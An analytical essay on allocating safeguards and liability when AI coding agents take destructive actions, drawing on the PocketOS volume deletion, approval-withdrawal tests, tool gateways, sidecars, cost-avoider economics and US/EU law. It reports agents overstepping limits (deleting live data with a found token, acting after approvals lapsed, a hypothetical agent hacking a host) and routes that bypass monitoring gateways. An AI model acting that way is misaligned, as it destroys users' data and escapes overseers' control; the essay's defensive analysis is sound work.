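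Santos-Grueiro also ran each of five models through 36 tasks in which an approval, or a condition it depended on, changed partway through. When not notified of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of the tasks by making an unauthorised change, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 that way. When notified, Sol did so in one task and Sonnet in none. In 14 of the tasks without a notice, the model could have found out by using its own tools, but Sol still went ahead in eight. A cautious model can therefore reliably obey a withdrawal it has received and still miss one it would have had to look for.

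Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use permit that expires and covers one exact change. The system that records approvals issues the permit, and the service uses it up in the same step as the change. This added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Unlike an ordinary token, the permit lets the service check what somebody approved, but not what they meant to approve. If the employee approved deleting the live volume after a glance at its identifier, the permit would be valid and the service would delete the volume.

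### The service as the only end

A tool provider's critics can instead treat the service as an end, because the volume exists only there, the loss happens there, and every route to the volume ends there.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for controlling them. A basic gateway reliably checks only one of the 15, an ordinary web request to a tool server. The most complete gateway design checks three and also blocks direct network connections. The PocketOS agent made a direct connection with curl, so the basic gateway would have missed it. Five routes, including background processes that keep running after a tool call has finished, avoid every design except one in the operating system's kernel. A control in the kernel can observe nearly everything, but its records don't include the contents of a request. Toyoda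 and colleagues tested only four routes and inferred the results for the others from the designs.

A recovery period at the service covers every route to deletion, but it is a complete safeguard only against deletions becoming final within 48 hours. It can't ensure that the right volume is deleted, because the service has no information about the employee's purpose. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which applies the end-to-end argument to networks of agents, finds a similar limit: a shared layer can't guarantee a correct answer, because only the application and its human owners have the ground truth.

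The service can also be an intermediary rather than an end. When an agent emails the wrong person, the sender's mail server only relays the message, and the harm happens at the recipient's end.

### A sidecar for an agent nobody trusts

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, read the end-to-end argument as saying that a function belongs at an end if only the end can carry it out completely. They treat the agent as the relevant end, but conclude that control belongs outside it because an agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably stop its own leaks. They want the network to enforce the rules instead, at a point that all of the agent's outgoing traffic must cross.

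Their design gives each agent a *sidecar*, a separate program that intercepts its tool calls, its messages to other agents and its requests to outside services. The firm also runs a *control plane*, which the agents cannot reach. It sends policies to the sidecars but does not decide individual requests. If a clear rule can settle a request, such as a rule on which addresses the agent may contact, the sidecar sends it to a rule engine. Otherwise it sends the request to a "semantic" engine, which assesses it using the user's intent, the state of the task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar then allows the request, redacts part of it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

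The 1984 paper offers some support for this. Saltzer and colleagues argued that applications should do their own encryption, but they saw a use for a network that encrypts everything, to keep a misbehaving program from exposing information. They regarded that as a separate requirement. Similarly, a sidecar can limit where an agent sends data without working out everything the user wanted.

But Tran and colleagues go further and claim that control outside the agent leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere. That doesn't follow, because even if the agent can't do the job completely, the network may not be able to either. They concede that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies to the semantic engine, and that the sidecar can't control what outside services do once data has left the firm. A deletion at a cloud host happens outside the firm. If the semantic engine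 received the employee's request about last month's test and a volume identifier, it would still have to query the host to determine whether the volume was live.

The design also assumes the firm can close every route around the sidecar, which Toyoda and colleagues' list suggests is difficult. Some of its decisions would again depend on a language model, since the control plane's policies include approved models for semantic evaluation. Tran and colleagues report no tests of their reference design, so there is no measure of how often those decisions would be right.

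The sidecar would also shift much of the work to the customer. Tran and colleagues have in mind an enterprise that already manages identities, access rules and data labels. A small firm that leaves a powerful token on a developer's machine is unlikely to run a control plane well. An agent builder or cloud host could run one for it, but someone would then have to decide which of them was responsible for the policies.

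### Putting a function where people trust it

The original argument assumed that the computers at the ends were reliable and that both sides wanted the same result. Clark, who co-wrote it, later revised it with Blumenthal. They proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", the principle that a function belongs wherever the people it serves can trust that it will be carried out properly.

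Their examples include spam and virus filters. Many people leave filtering to a mail provider, which can compare messages sent to many recipients and stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer. The provider is in the middle of the network, but the user has chosen to give it the job. Clark and Blumenthal call it "the ultimate insult" when users can't trust their own computers. A customer whose agent searches the disk for tokens is in much the same position.

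They also point out that trust is specific to a role. Somebody may trust a router to forward a message but not to keep it secret. A customer can reasonably trust a cloud host to keep deleted data for 48 hours, because this requires no judgement and the customer can test it with an empty volume. The customer has much less reason to trust the host to guess which volume an employee meant. The revision is therefore more useful than the original here, because it lets each party perform the parts of a safeguard it can be trusted with.

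Its weakness is that people may have no choice about whom to trust, or may choose badly. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa whose mail server kept losing messages. The users couldn't switch servers, so they numbered their emails and confirmed each number by reply. An outside backup serves the same purpose for a cloud host's customer. But the volunteer found out about the lost messages fairly quickly, whereas a customer may learn that wiping a volume also erases its backups only after a disaster.

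### When the facts become available

Some 2026 papers place controls according to time instead of trust. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that each check belongs at the stage when the information it needs first exists. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. The system can compare the robot's plan with the instruction before the robot moves. It needs current information about the building to find out that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can detect that the robot's arm is pressing too hard only while the arm is moving. They conclude that no single layer can certify all three kinds of safety.

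In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) also considers how clear the rule is and how hard a mistake would be to undo. For an agent that buys supplies, "purchases above 5,000 euros need human approval" suits an automatic check before the purchase, because the amount is known and the rule is exact. "Rank suppliers fairly" doesn't suit such a check, so Koch leaves it to the system's design, audits and human review. Koch also requires every control to have a named owner.

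*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds the stage at which a risk entered the system. At PocketOS, the risk entered when somebody created the token, well before the agent found it.

Applied to the storage left over from last month's test, these ideas give the following order.

| Fact | When it becomes available | Who has it | Control that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job involves only test storage | When the customer sets up access | Customer | A token limited to the test project |
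| The employee means last month's test | When the employee gives the instruction | Employee, model, harness | A question or a block before the request |
| The chosen volume is in use | When the request arrives, or earlier if the agent looks | Service | A refusal, or a preview of what would be lost |
| The approval still applies | When the service makes the change | Whoever records approvals | A single-use permit |
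| The deletion was a mistake | Minutes or days later | Customer | A recovery period or an outside backup |

Timing explains why one check isn't enough, but it doesn't determine who should provide each check. The provider's records may have shown for months that a volume was in use, but the harness has to get that fact from the provider at the time of the action.

### Two checks that each miss one case in ten

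Suppose a firm has two checks, and each misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the second check misses 10 percent of the requests that get past the first, so 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, get past both. If they fail on exactly the same requests, 10 percent get past both, and the second check adds nothing. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

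The two checks can fail on the same requests even if neither influences the other. Suppose 20 percent of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and each check misses half of these at random but none of the easy ones. Each check then misses 10 percent of harmful requests. Both checks miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent, which is five times the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent.

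Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a case close to this example by giving several checks the same 560 actions, all of which they should have blocked. Two Claude models each missed 10.5 percent. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but this happened 5.2 percent of the time. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent of the actions got past both the rules and one of the Claude models, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their failures were independent. Combining models from different companies helped little. A firm that already uses a model as a check would probably gain more from adding a different kind of check than another model.

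A set of rules isn't a reliable complement to a model everywhere. Yang tuned the rules on part of the test set, and they missed 52.9 percent of 87 cases from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud identity. The sample was also too small to prove that the rules and the models fail independently, and the test included no attacker who adapted to the checks. The figures count every request sent to a human reviewer as caught, which overstates the protection if the reviewer approves requests without reading them.

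*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Bensalem and colleagues warn that safety layers built on the same language model can also fail together.

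Two checks on an agent can fail together for reasons other than the difficulty of the case. If someone named the live volume "test-db", the name may mislead the model, the classifier and the person who approves the request. A single route can also bypass two checks, as the curl command at PocketOS would have bypassed both a tool gateway and any confirmation in Railway's MCP server. And a single operation can defeat two protections, as when deleting a volume also deletes its backups.

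People may even leave out one check because they trust the other. The M.I.T. programmers did this when they relied on the network's checksums, and so did the developer of the QGIS server that leaves confirmation to clients. If a client doesn't ask for confirmation either, the combined miss rate is 100 percent.

A recovery period should complement a classifier well, because it works even if nobody recognised the request as dangerous. If the classifier misses 10 percent of mistaken deletions and the customer fails to notice 10 percent of those within 48 hours, 1 percent of the mistakes become final. But the customer's miss rate may be an average over all mistaken deletions, and those the classifier misses may be harder to notice. For example, an archive that nobody has opened for months looks safe to delete, and nobody is likely to miss it within 48 hours.

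## Giving the duty to whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

A firm could keep adding checks until almost no mistaken deletion became final. But each check costs money or slows legitimate work, and eventually the checks cost more than the losses they prevent. Economists who study accidents have a rule for such cases that gives the duty to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. They mostly write about who should pay after an accident, because a party that has to pay for losses has a reason to prevent them.

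### From Coase to Calabresi

The rule grew out of a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), Coase argues that protecting B from A also harms A, so the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm" rather than how to stop A. A cloud host that delays every deletion by two days protects a customer whose agent made a mistake, but hinders a customer who needs to erase personal data today.

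If bargaining were free, customers would pay the host for a recovery period whenever it was worth more to them than it cost. But thousands of customers can't each negotiate with a host, and few of them know how likely a mistake is. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, a study of Coase's article, argues that the court decisions he discussed look more rational given how common such obstacles to bargaining, or *transaction costs*, are. When the parties can't bargain, a rule that makes one of them bear a loss also gives that party a reason to prevent it.

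In a 1970 book, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used a hypothetical bargain to define the cheapest cost avoider. If the law made an arbitrary party bear the cost of an accident, the cheapest cost avoider would be whoever that party would find it most worthwhile to bribe to behave differently. Calabresi and Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). A court should ask which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court doesn't have to make the comparison itself.

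The party that knows most may not be the one that can act, and Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that a court must then weigh knowledge against the ability to act. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS knew what its data was worth, Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to know how often their agent made mistakes, and Railway could delay the deletion. Railway arguably has useful knowledge too, because it receives deletion requests from every agent and, now that it keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, can count how often customers restore them.

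### Learned Hand's comparison

An older test does require the court to compare the costs. In cases from the 1940s, the American judge Learned Hand considered the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's cost with the reduction in expected loss, as *Legal Theory*, an introduction from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, does. One precaution may also prevent many accidents. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that if a $100 safety device prevents ten equal accidents, avoiding each one costs $10. This matters a great deal for software, where a single change can protect every customer.

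Hand's test can go wrong when two parties could each prevent the accident. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine an accident that costs $100, which the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was also careless receives nothing. The injurer can therefore skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend the $50 or lose in court. The victim then prevents the accident, but for $45 more than necessary. Abolishing the rule causes the reverse problem, because a victim who has the cheaper precaution can leave prevention to the injurer. Calabresi and Hirschoff propose counting the victim's carelessness only when the victim's precaution was the cheaper one.

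The same problem could arise in a dispute like the one between PocketOS and Railway. Under the traditional rule, PocketOS's carelessness with its token could excuse Railway completely, even if extending an existing 48-hour delay cost far less than getting every customer to manage tokens perfectly.

### Soft delete, a harness check and backups compared

Suppose a cloud host has 10,000 customers, all using the same coding agent. Each customer has a 0.2 percent chance per year of losing data worth $50,000 through a mistaken deletion. That makes 20 expected losses a year, or $1 million in total. Three parties can do something about it, at the following yearly costs:

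- The host can offer soft delete for $150,000, which prevents 80 percent of the losses.
- The agent builder can add a check to the harness for $300,000, which prevents half of the losses that would otherwise remain.
- The customers can keep outside backups for $100 each, or $1 million in total, which prevents 90 percent of the losses.

The best arrangement is the one with the lowest combined cost of safeguards and remaining losses.

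| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Soft delete | $150,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| Harness check | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Soft delete and harness check | $450,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 |
| Customer backups | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |

The host should act first. Soft delete would cost it about $9,400 for each of the 16 losses prevented a year, and each of those losses would have cost $50,000. If the host passed the cost on, each customer would pay $15 a year to avoid an expected loss of $80.

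Under Hand's test, whether the agent builder is negligent for leaving out the harness check depends on what the host has already done. Without soft delete, the check would cost $300,000 and prevent $500,000 in expected losses, so a court that considered only the agent builder would find it negligent to leave the check out. Once the host has soft delete, only $200,000 of expected loss remains. The check would prevent $100,000 of that, which is less than it costs, so leaving it out is reasonable.

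The check can still pay for itself if it protects several hosts. Each additional host with the same customers and the same soft delete saves $100,000, so the check breaks even with three hosts, and with four it saves $400,000 at a cost of $300,000. But this assumes that supporting another host costs the builder nothing. If the builder had to spend $100,000 a year per host to track which operations were destructive, the check would never pay for itself. It also assumes that every customer uses this builder's agent. If the agent caused only a quarter of each host's losses, the check would save $25,000 per host and would need more than 12 hosts to save more than it costs.

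Customer backups prevent more losses than soft delete, but the average customer would spend $100 to save $90. After the host introduces soft delete, a backup that catches 90 percent of the remaining losses saves the average customer only $18. But a customer with data worth $500,000 still has an expected loss of $200 a year after soft delete, so a $100 backup saves that customer $180. With these figures, backups are worthwhile for anyone whose data is worth more than about $278,000. A firm that couldn't survive losing its data might sensibly buy one even if its data is worth less, because expected loss doesn't account for the added harm of bankruptcy.

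### When the service is an email host

Now suppose the service sends email, and messages that agents send to the wrong people cause the same $1 million in expected losses. Soft delete doesn't help here, but the host could hold every outgoing message for ten minutes so the sender can cancel it. If senders notice 30 percent of the harmful mistakes in time, the hold saves $300,000 a year.

But the hold also delays every other message. If the 10,000 customers send 50 million messages a year and the delay costs them an average of two cents per message, through late login codes and stalled conversations, they lose $1 million a year. The hold then causes a net loss of $700,000 a year, before counting what the host pays to build it. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that prevention is more valuable when a harm is difficult to reverse, but that it risks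 being overbroad. The hold is overbroad because it delays 50 million messages to stop about six harmful ones.

A check on recipients in the agent's harness would do better. If it still costs $300,000 and prevents half the losses, it saves $500,000 and pays for itself on a single service. The agent builder should therefore act first here, whereas the tool provider should act first on deletion.

It may still be useful for the host to hold messages as a second safeguard. If agents sent 5 percent of the messages and the host could hold only those, the delay would cost $50,000. The hold would save another $150,000 after the harness check had halved the losses. The host would first have to know which messages came from agents.

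### Every agent or every service

A service's check protects that service from every agent, while a harness's check protects every service from one agent. The value of each can be written as a sum. If L(*i*, *j*) is the expected yearly loss that agent *j* causes at service *i*, then

saving from a check at service *i* = *s* × (L(*i*, 1) + L(*i*, 2) + …)

saving from a check in agent *j* = *h* × (L(1, *j*) + L(2, *j*) + …)

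where *s* and *h* are the fractions of losses that the checks prevent. The first sum runs over all the agents and the second over all the services. Each check is worth having if it saves more than it costs, counting only the losses that other checks leave.

The answer therefore depends partly on how many agents and services there are. Suppose there are 50 hosts like the one above, and five agent products cause all the losses. Soft delete at every host would cost $7.5 million and save $40 million, or about $5 for each dollar spent. Checks in all five harnesses would cost $1.5 million and save $25 million, or nearly $17 per dollar. The harness checks are the better first purchase, but soft delete would still be worth adding because it would save another $20 million.

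The case for harness checks is stronger when the service is small. A host with 500 customers has $50,000 in expected losses, so it would lose money by spending $150,000 on soft delete. Its customers have to rely on their agents or their own backups. A host is better placed to add the safeguard when its customers use hundreds of little-known agents, because one change covers them all.

### How writers on AI apply the test

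Legal writers have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI agents, but many of them leave out the service. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Kolt would judge the ability to prevent harm by the party's information about the agent, such as safety test results, and its power to change the agent's design or operation. Kolt prefers this to allocating liability by blame, because the people who design and operate agents could point to the agent's autonomy and deny responsibility. A rule based on how much control an operator actually exercised would also let operators escape liability, by controlling their agents less.

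The two parts of Kolt's criterion may favour different parties. A small host might prevent a loss cheaply but be unable to compensate anyone, while a large model developer could pay compensation but wouldn't know which volume was live. Kolt also measures prevention by a party's power over the agent, and the parties on Kolt's list all design, deploy or use agents. Railway's delay prevents permanent losses without changing the agent, so a court that followed the measure closely could overlook the cheapest safeguard.

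Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, find that the goal of avoiding accidents at least cost favours placing the duty on the AI provider rather than the user, because users may be unable to recognise or correct a defect in an agent. They also expect providers to resist, since providers can't anticipate how customers will use their agents. Following Coase, they would let the two sides divide the risk by contract once the law has clearly set their initial rights.

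Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, also names the developer as the least-cost avoider and adds that developers can spread the cost of safety through their prices. But Herbosch would hold users responsible when they knowingly take a risk, as when a doctor relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. Herbosch argues that users should bear more responsibility when they are better able to make an informed decision. On that view, PocketOS's share of responsibility depends partly on how clearly Railway explained what its tokens could do.

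The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* applies the same test but reaches the opposite answer, arguing that a securities firm with a compliance team can prevent breaches of securities law more cheaply than the developer of a general-purpose model can. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks that either the developer or the professional adviser may be the cheapest cost avoider when financial or legal AI gives negligent advice or fails to carry out a task properly. The writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different harms in mind. A compliance team's knowledge of securities law doesn't enable it to repair a model that deletes the wrong folder.

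IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, does include the service. It starts from what each party controls. In its main example, a user asks an agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The cloud host that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into its servers, causing more downtime and exposing other people's documents. The group asked whether such a host should have to guard against risks specific to agents, and suggested that the answer might depend on whether the host knew about, intended or wanted agents' use of its service. Railway offers an MCP server for agents, so it could hardly claim that it didn't expect them.

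If a party can prevent a loss cheaply, that is a reason to consider giving it the duty, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) agrees. But it doesn't settle who should have the duty. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that a victim doesn't acquire a duty to prevent someone else's misconduct just because they could have prevented it.

### Unknown costs and changing technology

Calabresi and Hirschoff quote Hand's warning that the elements of his test are practically impossible to estimate. Many lawyers accept this but still treat a rough version of the test as the ideal, a habit that *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises. The problem is serious for agents because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often they make destructive mistakes.

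Some conclusions still hold when the estimates are far off. In the cloud host example, soft delete pays for itself as long as each customer's yearly chance of a loss is above 0.0375 percent, less than a fifth of the assumed 0.2 percent. A much smaller error would change the conclusion about customer backups. Without soft delete, backups become worthwhile for the average customer once the chance rises from 0.2 to just over 0.22 percent. A regulator who knew only that the true rate was between 0.1 and 0.4 percent could confidently require soft delete but couldn't say whether every customer should buy a backup.

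A fairness problem would remain even if everyone knew the costs. After the host introduces soft delete, four customers a year still lose $50,000 each. Under Hand's test, victims bear such losses because they weren't worth preventing. Calabresi and Hirschoff reverse the test, so that the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than the resulting loss. They show that this would in theory prevent the same accidents but make injurers bear the losses that aren't worth preventing. Efficiency alone therefore can't determine who should bear the four customers' losses.

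Technology can also change who can prevent a loss most cheaply. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a 1980 article by Mario Rizzo, who listed the uncertainties of technological change among the difficulties with an efficiency test. Rizzo concluded that courts can't achieve efficiency and should prefer strict liability, which makes a party pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

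This is a practical problem because agents change quickly. If better training reduced the yearly chance of a loss from 0.2 to 0.02 percent, soft delete would cost $150,000 and save only $80,000. But the next model might raise the chance again, as GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions suggest, and a host can't remove and rebuild a safeguard with every release. A host might reasonably keep soft delete even in a year when it costs more than it saves, as insurance against a worse model. The duty should also go to a party that can repeat the comparison as costs change. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test allows for that better than a fixed list of required safeguards.

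### Keeping the other parties careful

Giving one party the whole duty can make the others careless. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to the parties behind an agent. When several parties can each reduce the expected harm, a rule that leaves one with nothing to lose encourages it to spend too little on prevention. IMDA's group raised a similar concern that users might use agents less responsibly if somebody else always paid.

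Suppose the cloud host in the example had to compensate every customer in full. The customer with data worth $500,000 would then have no financial reason to spend $100 on a backup, although the backup would save $180. One remedy is to make the host pay only if it fails to offer soft delete. The host then has a reason to offer it, and customers, who bear the remaining losses, have a reason to buy worthwhile backups. But the agent builder still pays nothing. Unless the law or its customers hold it to a standard of its own, it has no financial reason to add its check, even when the check would protect four hosts and save more than it cost.

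Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* also distinguishes how carefully a party acts from how much of a risky activity it undertakes. A party liable only for negligence can take the required care and ignore the extra accidents that come from doing more of the activity. A strictly liable party has to consider both its care and its level of activity. Under a negligence rule, an agent builder might add every check a court expected and still encourage customers to leave agents running all night, although each additional session brings some risk.

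This distinction weakens the argument in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that holding people liable for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented provides no deterrence. Liability may not make them supervise a particular action better, but a firm that expected to pay for its agent's unpredictable mistakes might use the agent less or keep it away from production data.

Another problem is that the responsible party may be unable to pay. A proposal in Lawfare and on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies share *residual liability*, the part of a catastrophic loss that exceeds the responsible company's ability to pay. It is modeled on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against an insurer that has failed. Each company might have to pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to monitor the others and share safety tools.

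The proposal concerns catastrophes. A large AI company could easily pay for one lost database, but a small host or a new agent builder might not be able to. A similar arrangement could therefore be useful for ordinary agents, with the other companies in the chain covering only what the responsible one couldn't pay.

Sharing every loss from the start would be a mistake, as the earlier figures show. If the host, the builder and the customers each bore a third of all losses, the host would still benefit from spending $150,000 on soft delete, because its share would fall by about $267,000. But a builder whose check protected four hosts would spend $300,000 to reduce its share by about $133,000. The builder would leave the check out, although it would reduce total losses by $400,000, and would find it worthwhile only if it protected more than nine hosts. Under the residual proposal, the responsible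 company pays as much as it can before anyone else contributes, so it keeps more of its reason to be careful.

IMDA's group also considered letting a victim claim the full amount from any of several companies, which would then divide it according to responsibility and control. The victim would no longer have to prove which company caused the loss, but the companies would still need complex technical evidence to settle their shares. The group suggested that one company, perhaps the one with the most money or the closest connection to the harm, could pay first and recover money from the others later. It expected that choosing this company would also be difficult.

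## Who bears the loss today, and what that rewards

Rules for dividing a loss among several companies matter only if the victim can make one of them pay. Under current contracts and US law, a firm whose agent deletes its database will usually bear most of the loss itself, so the other companies have less reason to prevent such losses.

### What the contracts leave with the customer

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, Cursor users bear all the risks of using the code and other output it suggests. Under a separate clause, users who turn on the feature that runs code without review accept the risk of data loss and become "solely responsible" for the feature's effects, including for having adequate safeguards and monitoring. If Crane had turned on that feature, Anysphere could argue that he had accepted the risk of this kind of loss.

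Even if a claim succeeded, the terms would exclude lost profits and other indirect damages, and cap the rest at the greater of $100 and the fees the customer paid in the previous six months. A customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $120, or about 0.24% of a $50,000 loss. Courts in many US states won't enforce such limits in cases of gross negligence, but gross negligence is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake.

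Anysphere had these terms before the PocketOS incident. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates the wording about users bearing all risks to 19 June 2025. A later version took effect on 13 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. For some business customers, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* replaces the standard terms.

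Hosting companies also leave much of the risk with customers. According to Railway's own summary, its *Terms of Service* disclaim some warranties, cap damages, and make customers responsible for securing their credentials and defending Railway against certain third-party claims. Railway provides its databases without a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about performance, and advises customers to set up backups and rehearse restoring them. Large customers can get more protection than the standard terms offer through an enterprise contract, which includes a service warranty and requires each side to cover the other for some third-party claims.

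Vercel, another hosting company, has changed its terms because of agents, to clarify "shared responsibility" for actions taken on a customer's account by Vercel's own AI services or by a third-party tool the customer has connected.

Contracts also don't link all the companies involved. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic that covered the incident. The car rental firms that lost their bookings were customers of PocketOS, not of Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic.

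### Why a negligence claim often fails

A victim without a useful contract might sue for negligence. In the US, the *economic-loss rule* generally blocks such a claim if the victim lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage. The details and exceptions vary by state.

One of the rule's two main uses is to prevent a company from using a negligence claim against another company to escape the terms of their contract. The justification is that the two sides could have bargained over the risk and the price, but this is weak when a small customer can only accept or reject online terms.

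The rule also limits claims by outsiders. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship couldn't use it during the repair. The US Supreme Court refused to make the dock pay for that loss. The rental firms would be in much the same position if they sued Railway over bookings that PocketOS stored there.

A victim might argue that deleted data is damaged property. US courts have disagreed about this in other settings, such as insurance. Even if PocketOS won that argument, Anysphere's cap would still apply, because it also covers negligence claims by customers. The rental firms never agreed to the cap, but they would find it harder to show that the data was their property.

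### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Mistaken orders raise a different problem, because the seller may have relied on them. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) explain why the law usually holds people to deals that their human agents had authority to make. If people could keep the profitable deals and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely deal with an agent. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable for the deal. Software cannot pay, so the loss has to fall on someone else.

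Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form contracts without a person reviewing them. Section 10 covers errors in electronic records and gives a party two main ways to avoid their effects.

The first applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. Suppose a furniture supplier has agreed to confirm every order above $5,000 with the buyer. A buyer's agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100, and the supplier ships them without confirming. If the buyer followed its part of the procedure, and confirmation would have revealed the mistake, the buyer can avoid the order. This gives both sides a reason to carry out a check they have agreed to, but no reason to agree to one.

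The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. A shop can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation page, so the rule rewards a simple safeguard. But it fits poorly when the individual's own agent makes the mistake, because it covers an error "made by the individual". Who pays will then probably depend on the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract.

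Section 10 also cancels only the legal effect of a record. It can release a buyer from an order, but it can't restore a deleted volume or undo the disclosure of a price proposal to the wrong Anna.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a much stronger claim. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by a defective product. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability, so a cap like Anysphere's wouldn't affect a claim under the directive.

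The directive also covers the makers of components, which can be software or digital services. A component's maker is liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer had control over including it. The company that sells a coding agent would normally be the manufacturer, and the developer of the model inside it would probably be a component maker. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. The model developer has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design, so the two companies might well argue over whether the model or the harness caused it.

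It is less clear how the directive would treat a cloud host. Hosted software can count as a product, but a victim would still have to show that immediate, permanent deletion made the software less safe than people are entitled to expect.

For the first time, the directive counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage in its own right. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, and its introductory notes extend the exclusion to data used only partly for work. Only individuals can claim, so PocketOS would be excluded both because it is a company and because its data was for professional use. A self-employed photographer could claim for deleted family pictures, but not for client work or an address book used for both.

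According to the notes, a victim may also have no material loss if they can retrieve the data for free, for example from a backup. This gives companies that sell to consumers a financial reason to make deletions recoverable. The incentive barely changes for business databases, where a single loss can be much larger.

### Whom mock jurors blame

If a US case gets past these obstacles, a jury may have to divide the fault. To test how people might do this, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to each judge two of four written scenarios.

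One scenario resembles the incidents described above. Mr V, who owns an online electronics shop, shares a web server with Mr U, a restaurant owner. Mr V manages the server but has ignored two emails from the server provider recommending its free backup feature. Mr U gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full, assumes order data more than a week old is useless, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to Mr V, who loses $100,000.

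Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that developed and ran it). About 36 percent blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. One participant gave it 65 percent of the fault for the lost data and put no separate blame on the deployer, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where a participant had blamed the AI (73 percent), the deployer didn't take on all of the AI's share. Some of it went to the victim in 23 cases, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. The 73 percent figure assumes that the deployer should answer for everything the AI did. A less demanding standard divides the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their original shares. By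 that standard, blame still shifted from the deployer to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases (27 percent).

In the data-loss scenario, participants assigned Mr V an average of 41 percent of the fault once the AI was excluded. He would receive about $59,000 of his $100,000 in a state that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, and nothing in a state that still follows contributory negligence.

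Participants weren't given the option of blaming the server provider, but one put half the fault on Mr V, partly because he had ignored the provider's emails. If real jurors reason in the same way, a provider can shift blame to customers by offering an optional backup and sending reminders, even if few customers turn it on. Turning it on for everyone would prevent more losses but might cost the provider more.

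Nguyen and colleagues propose *joint and several liability* for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect the whole award from either the user or the deployer, which helps if the user can't pay. Victims still wouldn't recover money they lost because jurors blamed them. To test whether jurors would distort their findings to trigger such a rule, the researchers told some participants about rules that sharply change who pays at a cut-off. Those participants' answers crossed a cut-off in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in a group told only about proportional rules.

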